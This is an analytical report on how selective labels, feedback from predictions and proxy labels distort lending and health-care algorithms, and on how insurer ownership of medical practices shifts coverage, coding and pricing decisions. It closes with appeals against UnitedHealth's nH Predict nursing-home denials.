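Randomizing a small share of decisions may reduce performance only slightly. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, found that randomizing 8% of decisions for nine months lowered the simulated collector's performance score by about half a percent, although the score doesn't capture every effect on cash. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting a lender's losses by setting a floor below the normal cutoff and testing only applicants who fall between the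 two. The lender still learns nothing about anyone below the floor.

### Retraining on the firm's own decisions

Firms retrain their models as new data arrive, but unless they accept some cases at random, retraining corrects only mistaken acceptances, because firms don't observe outcomes for the cases they reject.

Suppose a lender lends to any group that seems to repay at least 75% of the time and judges a new group by its first ten loans. If the group's true rate is 60% but the first loans go well, the lender keeps lending, sees defaults and lowers its estimate. If the true rate is 80%, there is about one chance in three that seven or fewer of the first ten borrowers repay. If that happens, the lender stops lending to the group, gets no more data on it, and keeps retraining on the same ten loans. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration* reaches a similar result in its own model, where a lender that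 never explores can settle on a cutoff that is too high and accept too few people from minority groups.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining a model only on the outcomes of the applicants it accepted can make its error as large as the model allows. In their example, every applicant would repay. 90% of applicants are type A and 10% are type B. The model has one setting, θ, which ranges from zero to some maximum. Raising θ raises type B's score and lowers type A's by the same amount. With complete data, the best choice is θ = 0, which treats the two types alike. But a lender that starts with any θ above zero accepts only type B. All of these borrowers repay, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. The lender ends up refusing 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and its records show no bad loans.

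The example is deliberately extreme, and a model with one more setting could have learned that everyone repays. But no amount of data from accepted applicants would have corrected this model. Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting a lower and an upper limit on each refused applicant's chance of repaying, then training the model for the worst case within those limits. The possible error shrinks as the lender refuses fewer people or knows more about those it refuses. In simulated lending, this method performed nearly as well as training on every applicant's outcome.

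### When the prediction changes the outcome

Besides missing some outcomes, the lender may change the ones it sees. A bank that considers a customer risky may charge him more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions that influence the outcomes they predict performative.

"Performative Prediction" uses D(θ) to denote the cases and outcomes that result from using a model with settings θ. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is tested on the data that its own use produces. The stable and optimal models can be different.

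Their example is a biased coin, and the same formulas fit a loan. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank treated everyone alike, and each point of predicted risk above 50% adds 0.2 points to the actual risk through higher interest. The bank's first model predicts 70%. The bank acts on that prediction, and 74% default. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. Retraining settles at 75%, where prediction and outcome agree exactly, so the model is perfect by the usual test even though its predictions cause five of those 75 points.

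The optimal model is worse for borrowers because it predicts a default rate of about 83% and pushes the actual rate to about 77%. This lowers its average squared error, since outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. Defaults cost money, so a bank wouldn't necessarily want this, but a team rewarded only for accuracy might drift toward this model if they also influenced interest rates.

Nursing home predictions could behave similarly, since an insurer that ends a stay on the predicted day makes the model look accurate. A refusal can also keep someone from building a better record. In the simulated lending market of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), a credit score rises by one point after a repaid loan, falls by one after a default, and stays the same after a refusal.

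Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when outcomes respond only weakly to changes in the model, but may never converge if the response is too strong. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that retraining can converge even when the model's influence is much stronger. The result applies when outcomes depend partly on an underlying signal the model doesn't affect, such as a borrower's ability to pay, and partly on the model's own prediction. If the training method penalizes large predictions heavily enough, retraining converges on a multiple of the underlying signal. The model then ranks people correctly, though the predicted levels may be off. The ranking can still be wrong if the model influences some people more than others.

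Hardt also shows how a firm could measure its model's influence from three successive versions. In the loan example, these predict default rates of 70%, 74% and 74.8%. The predictions rise by 4 points and then by 0.8, and the ratio of the second change to the first, 0.2, is the strength of the feedback. The bank can then calculate that its 74% prediction added 0.2 × (74 − 50) = 4.8 points to the default rate, and subtract them from 74.8% to recover the original 70%. The method works only if nothing else changed between versions, which is a strong assumption for a loan market.

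His theorems hold when a model changes how often each kind of case appears in the data, as long as every kind keeps appearing. A lender with a fixed cutoff doesn't meet this condition, because it never sees outcomes for applicants below the cutoff. Accepting a small number of those applicants at random would supply the missing outcomes, which would reveal false denials and bring the lender closer to the conditions under which retraining can be trusted.

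Most of the recent work on these problems consists of proofs and simulations. Methods for evaluating AI on past human decisions are closer to practical use. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes one that its developers applied to a real criminal justice setting. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022, revised 2025) addresses the harder case in which past decision-makers knew things the data omit. These methods make their assumptions explicit, but they can't recover outcomes that never happened.

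### Labels that stand in for something else

A firm can record an outcome for every case and still draw the wrong conclusions if that outcome is a proxy label, meaning a stand-in for what the firm cares about. The best-documented example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied the algorithm at a large academic hospital that used it. They had risk scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

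At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same score. The algorithm didn't use race as an input. Its maker had trained it to predict the cost of patients' care rather than their need for it, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this difference in cost to poorer access to care and to the way the health system treats Black patients. The algorithm's cost predictions were nearly unbiased, so anyone who checked them against actual costs would have found little wrong.

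To measure the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model would close the gap completely, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict. The researchers therefore also trained three new models on different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

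| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable cost means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share and moderately reduced accuracy in predicting cost.

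Doctors had the authority to correct the algorithm's choices, but they changed little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

Outside researchers found the fault using a customer's records, and had no contact with the algorithm's maker until they finished the analysis. The maker then repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3.7 million insured patients and got the same result: Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers suggested a new label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept working with the maker, unpaid, to build the improvement into a later version.

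The maker could therefore have found the fault in its own data years earlier. It had little reason to look, since predicting cost was standard across the industry and the algorithm did it well. More data wouldn't have helped. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that adding predictors can make a model worse when its label is a proxy. A patient who lives far from a clinic may spend less without being any healthier. Including distance would improve a prediction of her cost but could make her seem to need less help. A firm that merges with its suppliers to get more data could in this way predict cost more precisely and still misjudge which patients need help.

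### Who is in a position to look

Ownership affects who can run these tests and who wants to. An integrated lender can accept applicants at random without another firm's permission, and it can link each decision to repayment. Monedo and the South African lender both made their own lending decisions and had a commercial reason to test them, because a lender loses a profitable customer when it wrongly denies a loan.

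A Medicare Advantage insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care, so it has much less reason to pay for a random sample of the nursing home days it would otherwise refuse and compare how those patients fared with how refused patients did. Appeals expose some mistaken denials without the insurer's help, but only those that somebody contests.

When one organization builds a model and another makes the decisions, the developer can't choose who gets a loan or a nursing home bed, and it may never learn what happened to the applicants unless its customers report the outcomes. A developer with its own product can collect some outcomes directly.

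A developer with many customers does have one advantage, which is that it can compare their decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method relies on differences between decision-makers. Suppose two lenders get similar applicants, and one accepts 90 in every 100 while the other accepts 70. An evaluator takes the first lender's 90 borrowers, removes the 20 that the model scores as riskiest, and compares defaults among the remaining 70 with defaults among the second lender's 70. All of these outcomes are on record, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess any of them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on the same idea, that someone refused by one decision-maker might have been accepted by another.

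An integrated firm can no longer learn from differences between reviewers' decisions if it replaces its many reviewers' judgments with one model and one cutoff. The same can happen when the model vendor is a separate firm. A vendor that serves several insurers can learn from differences between their decisions, but those differences shrink if every insurer follows its model closely.

The deployer may hold the most useful data. In the case that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the algorithm's maker had claims and scores, while the hospital also had blood tests, blood pressure readings and its patients' own reports of their race. The researchers could examine the algorithm because the hospital kept these records and gave them access. If one company had owned both the hospital and the algorithm, it could have fixed the algorithm sooner, but it could also have refused to let anyone examine it.

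These checks are getting easier for customers to do themselves. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used the health cost data again to test a method for spotting a badly chosen label. The method needed the records of only 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. A single hospital could do this if it has outcomes to compare with the label its vendor chose.

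## How ownership changes which errors a firm accepts: insurers that own medical practices

Even when a model's predictions are accurate, a firm has to choose how likely a need must be before it approves a request. If a patient has a 60% chance of needing a treatment, whether that is enough for an insurer depends on what wrongly approving or wrongly denying the treatment would cost it. Buying another firm changes those costs. Some of the best evidence on how they change comes from insurers that own medical practices, because their payments leave records that economists can study.

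### The approval threshold

Let p be the probability that the patient needs the care. A is what a false approval costs the firm and D is what a false denial costs it, each compared with making the right decision. Approving carries an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and denying carries an expected cost of pD. Approval is therefore the cheaper choice when

p ≥ A / (A + D)

A firm for which A is $10,000 and D is $2,000 approves only when p is above 0.83. A firm with the same A but a D of $30,000 approves when p is above 0.25. The first firm refuses the patient with a 60% chance, and the second approves. Both use the same model and believe its prediction, so testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the difference.

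For an insurer that receives a fixed payment per member, let c be the cost of the treatment, and h the average later cost of refusing someone who needed it, which could include a hospital stay, a lost appeal or a member leaving. A false approval wastes c. A false denial saves c now but costs h later, so D is h − c and the threshold simplifies to c/h.

| Cost of the care to the firm (c) | Later cost of a wrong refusal (h) | Firm approves when p is at least |
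|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $12,000 | 0.83 |
| $10,000 | $40,000 | 0.25 |
| $4,000 | $12,000 | 0.33 |
| $10,000 | $8,000 | never |

In the last row, the insurer saves money by refusing even patients who certainly need the care, which is a plausible case. At traditional Medicare's average prices for 2022, a nursing home stay cost about $12,700 more than a month of home health visits, so an insurer paying those prices would gain from wrongly refusing the stay unless the refusal later cost it more than that difference. Medicare Advantage insurers must by law cover care that traditional Medicare covers, and most reviewers presumably take that duty seriously. The formula describes the financial pressure on reviewers, which comes through budgets, staff targets and the time they have for each file.

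The third row shows what can happen when the insurer buys the practice that provides the care. The insurer still pays $10,000 on paper, but the treatment costs the practice only $4,000 in staff time and supplies, so the other $6,000 stays within the group. The threshold drops from 0.83 to 0.33, so the group approves more care from its own doctors.

An independent doctor loses nothing by referring a patient to an expensive surgeon. If an insurer buys the doctor's practice, the doctor then works for the firm that pays the surgeon's bill, and may refer less often or choose someone cheaper. The purchase can therefore produce more false denials of outside care, along with more false approvals of the practice's own care.

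### When a diagnosis is worth money

Insurer-run practices provided an estimated 4.2% of primary care for Medicare patients in 2023, up from 0.8% in 2016, according to a study by researchers at the Brookings Institution and Cornell that Healthcare Dive reported. Optum, the part of UnitedHealth Group that provides care, had about 2.7% nationally and almost 45% in Snohomish County, Washington. Insurers owned more practices in places where Medicare Advantage was popular. Loren Adler, one of the researchers, suspects this is partly because of how the government pays for diagnoses.

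The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer more for a sicker member. It calculates a risk score from the member's age, gender and diagnoses in the previous year, and multiplies the score by a local rate. In Denver in 2017, one full point of risk score was worth about $800 a month, or $9,600 a year. Without this adjustment insurers would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them, but it also means that each diagnosis that counts toward the score increases the insurer's payment.

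A doctor who records a diagnosis is also making a decision under uncertainty, and can record a condition the patient doesn't have or miss one that the patient does. Let A be what the first error costs the firm, in audit penalties for instance, and D what the second costs. If the government pays R for a recorded diagnosis whether or not it is correct, the firm does best to record it when

p ≥ (A − R) / (A + D)

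Suppose A is $3,000 and D is $1,000. With no payment, the firm would record the condition when it is at least 75% likely. A payment of $2,000 lowers the threshold to 25%.

In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) estimate that such decisions together raise the risk scores of members of private Medicare plans 6% to 16% above what the same people would have in traditional Medicare, where most doctors' pay doesn't depend on diagnoses. The difference was larger in plans owned by health care providers. The higher scores add billions of dollars to public spending. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, estimated that the government would overpay Medicare Advantage insurers by a total of $84 billion in 2025, almost half of it because of coding.

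A higher score may be accurate. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to record every condition, so some of the difference may come from earlier records that were incomplete. HealthLeaders describes a Wall Street Journal analysis in which the scores of one group of UnitedHealth patients rose by 55% on average in their first year in its plans, compared with 30% for new members of all Medicare Advantage plans. A UnitedHealth spokesman made this argument in reply, saying the company's practices lead to "more accurate diagnoses."

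The firm, however, gains by adding a diagnosis that someone left out and loses by removing one that doesn't belong, so it has an incentive to correct only the first kind of error. Hughes (2026), in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*, reports that two shareholder groups have accused UnitedHealth of shutting down an internal audit of its Medicare billing. If the accusation is true, the company stopped an audit that could have cost it money.

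Unsupported diagnoses could also make any model trained on the records less accurate. Suppose 100 patients have heart failure and each needs $20,000 of care a year. The firm then records heart failure for 50 healthier people who need $8,000 each. The average for patients with the diagnosis falls to $16,000, so a model trained on these records will underestimate what the 100 patients with heart failure need. A model that compares patients by diagnosis, as nH Predict does, would be vulnerable to this error. An insurer that owns the practice, the records and the model would be well placed to notice it, but removing the unsupported diagnoses would reduce its revenue.

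### One practice in Denver

Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Aligning Incentives or Gaming the System?*, show both the costs and the savings from an insurer's 2017 purchase of a Denver primary care practice with about 80 doctors and 39,000 patients. They don't name the insurer. They used records for 2015 to 2019 from a state database to which Colorado requires insurers to submit their claims.

Grasley and Guido compared patients within the practice, which went on treating members of other insurers after the purchase. They couldn't just compare the practice with others in Colorado, because the buyer was changing how it paid many of those at the same time. If the buyer's Medicare Advantage members gained new diagnoses faster than other insurers' members who saw the same doctors, the buyer's incentives were the likely cause. The researchers followed the same patients from year to year and counted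 only the diagnoses this practice made.

The buyer's members gained 0.104 points of risk score in the year of the purchase, relative to the others, and 0.188 points two years later. At the Denver rate, these gains were worth $998 and $1,805 per patient per year. The gain averaged $1,508 over the three years, about 30% of the level before the purchase. More patients had at least one diagnosis that counted, and those who did had more of them, but the average diagnosis was no more severe. Part of the gain would occur if doctors simply saw more of their patients every year, because a chronic condition such as diabetes drops out of the score unless a doctor records it again.

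If the buyer's members had become sicker, they should also have received more treatment. But tests, such as blood tests, rose about five times as much as treatments, such as dialysis, so a real decline in health is an unlikely explanation. The new diagnoses may still have been correct, since some tests may have found early disease that needed only watching. Grasley and Guido can't observe patients' true health, so they can't tell whether the practice diagnosed too much after the purchase or too little before it.

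Their theoretical model explains how paying for diagnoses could both create false ones and uncover missed disease. A doctor records a diagnosis without testing when she is fairly sure the patient is ill, tests when she is unsure, and does neither when the patient is probably healthy. The payment lowers both thresholds. She needs less certainty to skip the test, so she makes more false diagnoses, and she tests some apparently healthy patients she would previously have left alone, so she finds disease that would have been missed. Both changes raise the total number of diagnoses. Whether patients are better off depends on how many fall near each threshold and how much harm each error does, and claims data don't show either of these.

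The comparison has some weak points. Grasley and Guido had only two years of data from before the purchase, and in 2016 the practice treated 6,289 of the buyer's Medicare Advantage members but only 1,119 from other insurers. Scores based only on the practice's own diagnoses moved roughly in parallel for the two groups before the purchase. But scores based on every doctor's diagnoses fell by 0.111 points for the buyer's members relative to the others in the year before the purchase, so some of the later increase in those scores may have been a rebound.

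The purchase had a different effect on commercial patients, who mostly had insurance through an employer. Insurers get no extra payment for these patients' diagnoses, but they do pay for specialists. Grasley and Guido modeled how doctors and patients weigh expected cost, quality and distance when choosing a specialist, then estimated how much more weight the practice gave to cost after the purchase. The practice sent the buyer's members to cheaper specialists for hospital care, which saved between $255 and $321 per referral, or about 18% of the average cost. The insurer owned no hospitals in the area, so it wasn't just sending business to itself.

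These savings totaled roughly $42,000 to $53,000 across 165 referrals, while the coding gains come to about $9.5 million a year if the average increase is multiplied by the buyer's 6,289 members at the practice. The savings on outpatient referrals are also doubtful. Grasley and Guido report an average of $26 per referral, but this comes entirely from home visits and from the version of their model that doesn't adjust for specialists' quality. In the version that does, the same categories average an increase of about $34.

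Lower prices also don't necessarily mean less waste. A specialist may charge less because she has less bargaining power, in which case the insurer's saving is her loss. The study also doesn't measure whether patients who went to cheaper specialists recovered as well, so its results don't establish that any of these referrals were errors.

Brown University School of Public Health's *When UnitedHealth bought doctor practices, Medicare Advantage spending rose* (2026) describes a working paper that followed more than 200 practices bought by UnitedHealth, with about 4,500 primary care providers and over 500,000 Medicare patients. The researchers used Medicare records from 2016 to 2022 to compare these practices with similar ones that UnitedHealth didn't buy. Doctors recorded more conditions after the purchase, although the mix of patients stayed much the same. Patients were no less likely to go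 to a hospital or an emergency room. Hospital use is a rough measure of quality, but the usual justification for these purchases is better coordination of care, which should have reduced those visits.

The Brown team estimates that the purchases added about $265 million to Medicare Advantage payments in 2022, and that most of this went to UnitedHealth's competitors, because the practices still treated many of their members. This is hard to reconcile with the Denver result, where the scores of other insurers' members didn't rise significantly. UnitedHealth may have introduced coding routines that its practices applied to everyone. Rival insurers may also have had contracts that paid some practices more for sicker patients. Either way, the owner's share of the insurance revenue can't be the whole explanation, because an owner with only that motive would have had no reason to raise payments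 to its rivals.

### Contracts that do the same work

In Denver, the insurer got much the same result from practices it never bought. From 2016 it signed pay-per-patient contracts with many practices, covering about half of its Medicare Advantage members in the data. These contracts pay a practice a fixed amount for each patient's care, adjusted for the patient's risk score. The practice earns more when the score rises and keeps at least part of what it doesn't spend, so errors affect its finances much as they affect the insurer's.

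Grasley and Guido estimate that these contracts raised payments to the insurer by $1,949 per patient per year at practices it didn't own. The matching estimate for the practice it bought is $1,861, using the broader measure that counts every doctor's diagnoses. The two estimates are statistically indistinguishable.

Contracts had nearly the same effect on diagnoses as the purchase did, so the cause of the extra diagnoses seems to be the payment, which an insurer can arrange either way, rather than the purchase itself. Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership predicts this wherever a contract can specify what matters, and a risk score is easy to write into a contract. Blocking the Denver purchase might therefore have changed little.

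The purchase may still have mattered, because the practice adopted a pay-per-patient contract at the same time and the study can't separate the two effects. A small practice may not be able to afford the software and staff that these contracts require. In one survey that Grasley and Guido cite, more than half of doctors in independent practices gave easier participation in such payment schemes as a key reason for selling. A practice that would never have signed alone may sign once an insurer owns it. In that case, blocking the sale would also prevent the increase in coding. Practices that signed in 2016 had increases two or three times as large as those that signed in 2018, so the average effect of the contracts is a poor guide to what any particular practice would have done.

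Ownership doesn't always lead to aggressive coding. KFF's *Consolidation and Integration in Health Care* (2026) cites Kaiser Permanente as an early example of a health plan integrated with physician groups. According to *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025), Kaiser coded only slightly more intensely than traditional Medicare in 2021. UnitedHealth's average risk score was 0.28 points higher than it would have been under traditional Medicare's coding patterns, compared with 0.19 for all Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth received $13.9 billion of the $33 billion in extra payments that year. Differences between the insurers' members could account for some of this, but they would have to be large.

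Even UnitedHealth works with most of its doctors through contracts. Its chief executive said in 2024 that Optum employed just under 10,000 doctors and had affiliations with another 80,000. A rule that applied only to practices the company owns would miss most of these doctors.

Medicare is testing an arrangement that aligns incentives without ownership. In June 2025 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, announced a six-year trial called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), to begin in six states in January 2026. It applies to traditional Medicare, which had seldom required prior approval. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of services, including skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. The agency pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent.

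Suppose the share is a tenth. A company that refuses a $10,000 treatment earns $1,000, so c is $1,000. It won't pay for the hospital stay that may follow a wrong refusal, so h is only what the agency's rules and repeat reviews cost it. If h averages $1,250, the company earns most by approving only when p is at least 0.8. If h averages less than $1,000, it earns most by refusing everyone. A small share doesn't protect patients by itself, because the threshold depends on the size of the reward relative to the penalty.

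The agency's design includes such penalties and other safeguards. It adjusts the companies' pay for quality, a clinician has to make any refusal, and doctors can resubmit requests. These measures work only if someone notices wrong refusals. Separate ownership helps with this because traditional Medicare still pays for the patients' other care and has the claims. Without the technology company's permission, Medicare could check whether patients who were refused a treatment later went to emergency rooms. It could also approve a random sample of the requests that a company wanted to refuse and compare the outcomes.

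### The prices a group pays itself

Ownership lets an insurer and its medical practice set a price that both are indifferent to, which independent firms can't easily do by contract. When an insurer pays its own practice, a higher price moves money from one part of the group to another, but it can still matter a great deal to regulators and customers.

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, requires insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on patient care in individual and small-group plans, and at least 85% in large-group plans. The share spent on care is called the medical loss ratio, and an insurer that falls short has to refund the difference. The rule is based on the assumption that money spent on care has left the insurer. A hypothetical large-group insurer collects $1 billion in premiums and owns some of the practices that treat its members.

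| $ million | Ordinary internal price | Internal price raised by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to outside providers | 600 | 600 |
| Paid to its own practices | 200 | 250 |
| Reported medical loss ratio | 80% | 85% |
| Refund to customers | 50 | 0 |
| Left in the group, before its other costs | 350 | 400 |

Patients receive the same care in both columns, but the group keeps an extra $50 million because it labeled more of its revenue as medical spending.

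The rule could also change which requests the group approves. Suppose the insurer is well short of 85%, and a member requests approval for a $10,000 treatment she doesn't need, at one of the group's own practices. The insurer pays $10,000, and the refund it owes falls by the same amount. The practice receives the $10,000 and spends $4,000 on the treatment, so the group gains $6,000 from the false approval. A is now negative in the formula, so the group does best by approving every such request. None of the studies of internal prices tested whether insurers approve unneeded treatment for this reason, and most critics of insurers worry about the opposite error, false denials.

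In *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, Arnold and Fulton (2025) looked for signs of inflated internal prices in the payment data that insurers must publish. Optum practices may simply be expensive, so the researchers used rival insurers' prices as a benchmark. According to Healthcare Dive, UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 62% more than its rivals did, and paid other practices 38% more than its rivals did. Relative to rivals' prices, it therefore paid Optum practices 17% more than other practices (1.62 / 1.38 ≈ 1.17). Where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the market, this gap was 61%. Arnold and Fulton argue that the medical loss ratio is more likely to restrict profits in markets with less competition, which would give the group more reason to raise internal prices there.

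UnitedHealth called the study "flat-out wrong" and accused its funders of bias. It said it pays Optum in line with other providers and couldn't offer competitive plans if it paid 17% more. Its objection to the sample is reasonable, since the researchers examined 14 procedure codes and only 705 of more than 385,000 observations were payments from UnitedHealthcare to Optum, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study suggests UnitedHealthcare pays Optum docs more than other providers*. The 61% figure is based on some fraction of those 705 payments. The argument about competition is less convincing for the markets where UnitedHealthcare is largest, because it faces the least pressure there to keep premiums down.

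A later study of surgery centers suggests the opposite. *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures*, in Becker's ASC Review, summarizes the study, which appeared in the September 2026 issue of *Health Affairs* and used 2023 prices. UnitedHealth owns about 300 outpatient surgery centers (ASCs) through Optum.

| Average facility fee | UnitedHealthcare | Other large insurers | UnitedHealthcare's fee as a share of theirs |
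|---|---|---|---|
| Arthroscopy, centers UnitedHealth owns | $4,401 | $5,840 | 75% |
| Arthroscopy, other centers | $5,463 | $7,149 | 76% |
| Colonoscopy, centers UnitedHealth owns | $1,690 | $3,315 | 51% |
| Colonoscopy, other centers | $2,618 | $3,502 | 75% |

The last column allows the same kind of comparison as Arnold and Fulton's. For arthroscopy, ownership made almost no difference to the fee relative to what rivals paid. For colonoscopy, UnitedHealthcare paid its own centers about a third less than its discount elsewhere would imply. One would expect a low internal price from a group that passes on the saving from removing a markup or wants to keep premiums low in a competitive market.

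The two studies cover different services and years, so both could be right. A group can set a high internal price for one service and a low one for another, as suits it, so the price is a poor guide to what the care costs. AIR's *Medicare Advantage Fraud Waste Abuse Policy Options* (2026) points out that data on ownership and internal prices are scarce and that regulations generally assume insurers and providers are separate. An auditor checking the medical loss ratio would need the practices' actual costs, which the published prices don't show.

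### Claims paid with an employer's money

Many large employers are self-insured, meaning they pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. The insurer decides which claims to approve, but a false approval spends the employer's money, so A in the formula falls to almost nothing. A false denial still brings the insurer complaints from workers and arguments with hospitals. If A is $200 and D is $2,000, the insurer does best to approve any claim with at least a 9% chance of being valid.

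In October 2026 six employers alleged something very similar. Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren, Whirlpool, W.W. Grainger, Aramark and Sterling Jewelers accused UnitedHealth of routinely approving false, fraudulent and inflated claims with their health plans' money while collecting undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). If the fees grew with the payments, A would have been below zero. These are allegations, and an insurer's incentive to pay bad claims doesn't show that it paid them.

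Kraft Heinz had made a similar complaint about another insurer, Aetna. Wille's *Kraft Panel Sues Aetna for Health Plan Missteps, Claims Data* describes a 2023 lawsuit alleging that Aetna aimed most of its fraud detection at plans it insured itself and protected employer-funded plans less. This would be the cleanest test of the threshold formula, because one company with the same staff and software would be treating the same claim differently depending on whose money was at stake. The data that could settle the question belong to Aetna, and Kraft Heinz also accused it of refusing to hand over its claims records.

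A union health fund in Minneapolis had enough information to count the alleged errors. Its plan excluded treatment for obesity, with one narrow exception. In July 2025 its trustees sued Optum Rx, UnitedHealth's pharmacy benefit manager. Bloomberg Law's *OptumRx Weight-Loss Drug Claim Approvals Drive New Lawsuit* (2025) reports their claim that the company had approved more than 3,600 prescriptions for Wegovy, Zepbound and similar drugs, costing the fund over $4.3 million. Optum Rx denied the allegations, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Union health plan sues Optum Rx for covering costly weight loss drugs*. The patients had no reason to complain, so the fund had to look for mistakes itself.

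## How wrong decisions are found and reversed: appeals against insurers

Appeals catch some of the errors that insurers have little incentive to look for, because patients who are wrongly refused care have good reason to complain. In 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million requests for prior approval and denied 3.2 million, according to figures from the research group KFF cited in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Patients and their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, leaving the other 2.8 million unchallenged, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

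### From a prediction to a courtroom

In May 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in a fall. After a month immobile, he began physical therapy in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare, his Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for the stay from July 1 and stopped on July 20, telling him that more days were "not medically necessary." His therapist's notes recorded weakness and limited movement. His family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023, roughly $150,000 in all. This account comes from the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, in which his estate is the lead plaintiff. UnitedHealth admits that it paid only until July 20 but denies that it ignored his records.

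A refusal like this one can pass through six stages.

| Stage | Who decides | Who holds the records | Who pays for the care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Nobody yet; nH Predict estimates the length of stay | NaviHealth | Insurer |
| Review | A care coordinator can approve more days, but only a doctor can refuse them | NaviHealth and the nursing home | Insurer |
| Denial | A NaviHealth doctor | NaviHealth and the nursing home; the patient gets a notice | Patient, from the date in the notice |
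| Internal appeal | Insurer | Insurer and nursing home | Patient, unless the insurer gives way |
| Outside review | A Medicare contractor, then an administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council | Insurer and nursing home, with copies for the reviewer | Patient, unless the reviewer reverses the denial |
| Court | A federal judge | Insurer, until the court orders it to share them | Patient or her estate |

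At the third stage, the patient becomes responsible for the bill but does not receive the records. Medicare requires a standard notice when coverage of a nursing home stay ends, but the patient gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals, so she has to decide whether to appeal before seeing the full reasons. The plaintiffs allege that staff also refused to share nH Predict's reports and called them proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this.

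The outside reviewers are independent organizations that can reinstate payment in an individual case but, like the judge in Frances Walter's case, have no power over the model. The later stages are also slow. Chris Comfort, the chief operating officer of Calvary Hospital, told Ross and Herman that an appeal can last up to two and a half years and that the patient may die before it ends.

Even a patient who wins an appeal may have to appeal again. Glennette Kell entered a nursing home on August 30, 2023, after emergency surgery on her leg, and her doctor expected her to need about three months there. UnitedHealthcare told her it would stop paying on September 16. On September 27 the outside reviewer found that ending her care was "not appropriate," but UnitedHealthcare had sent a second denial the day before, for the following period. The same reviewer rejected her next appeal on October 10,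 although pins still immobilized her leg and she couldn't walk. She paid about $10,000 to stay. After another operation in November her doctor recommended a nursing home again, but she expected a refusal and went home, a decision that wouldn't appear in any count of denials.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth instructs staff to issue a new denial after every lost appeal. UnitedHealth denies this. Repeated reviews are legitimate in themselves, since patients recover and may no longer need the stay. But a reversal that covers only the days already in dispute leaves the insurer free to make the same mistake about later days.

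### What nH Predict did

NaviHealth began managing nursing home care for UnitedHealthcare on July 1, 2019, as an outside contractor. UnitedHealth bought it ten months later for $2.5 billion. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024. It still serves other insurers.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, knew that the model had a 90% error rate, and disciplined or fired employees who went against its predictions. They want to represent everyone who has been denied benefits by a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan because of the model since November 2019.

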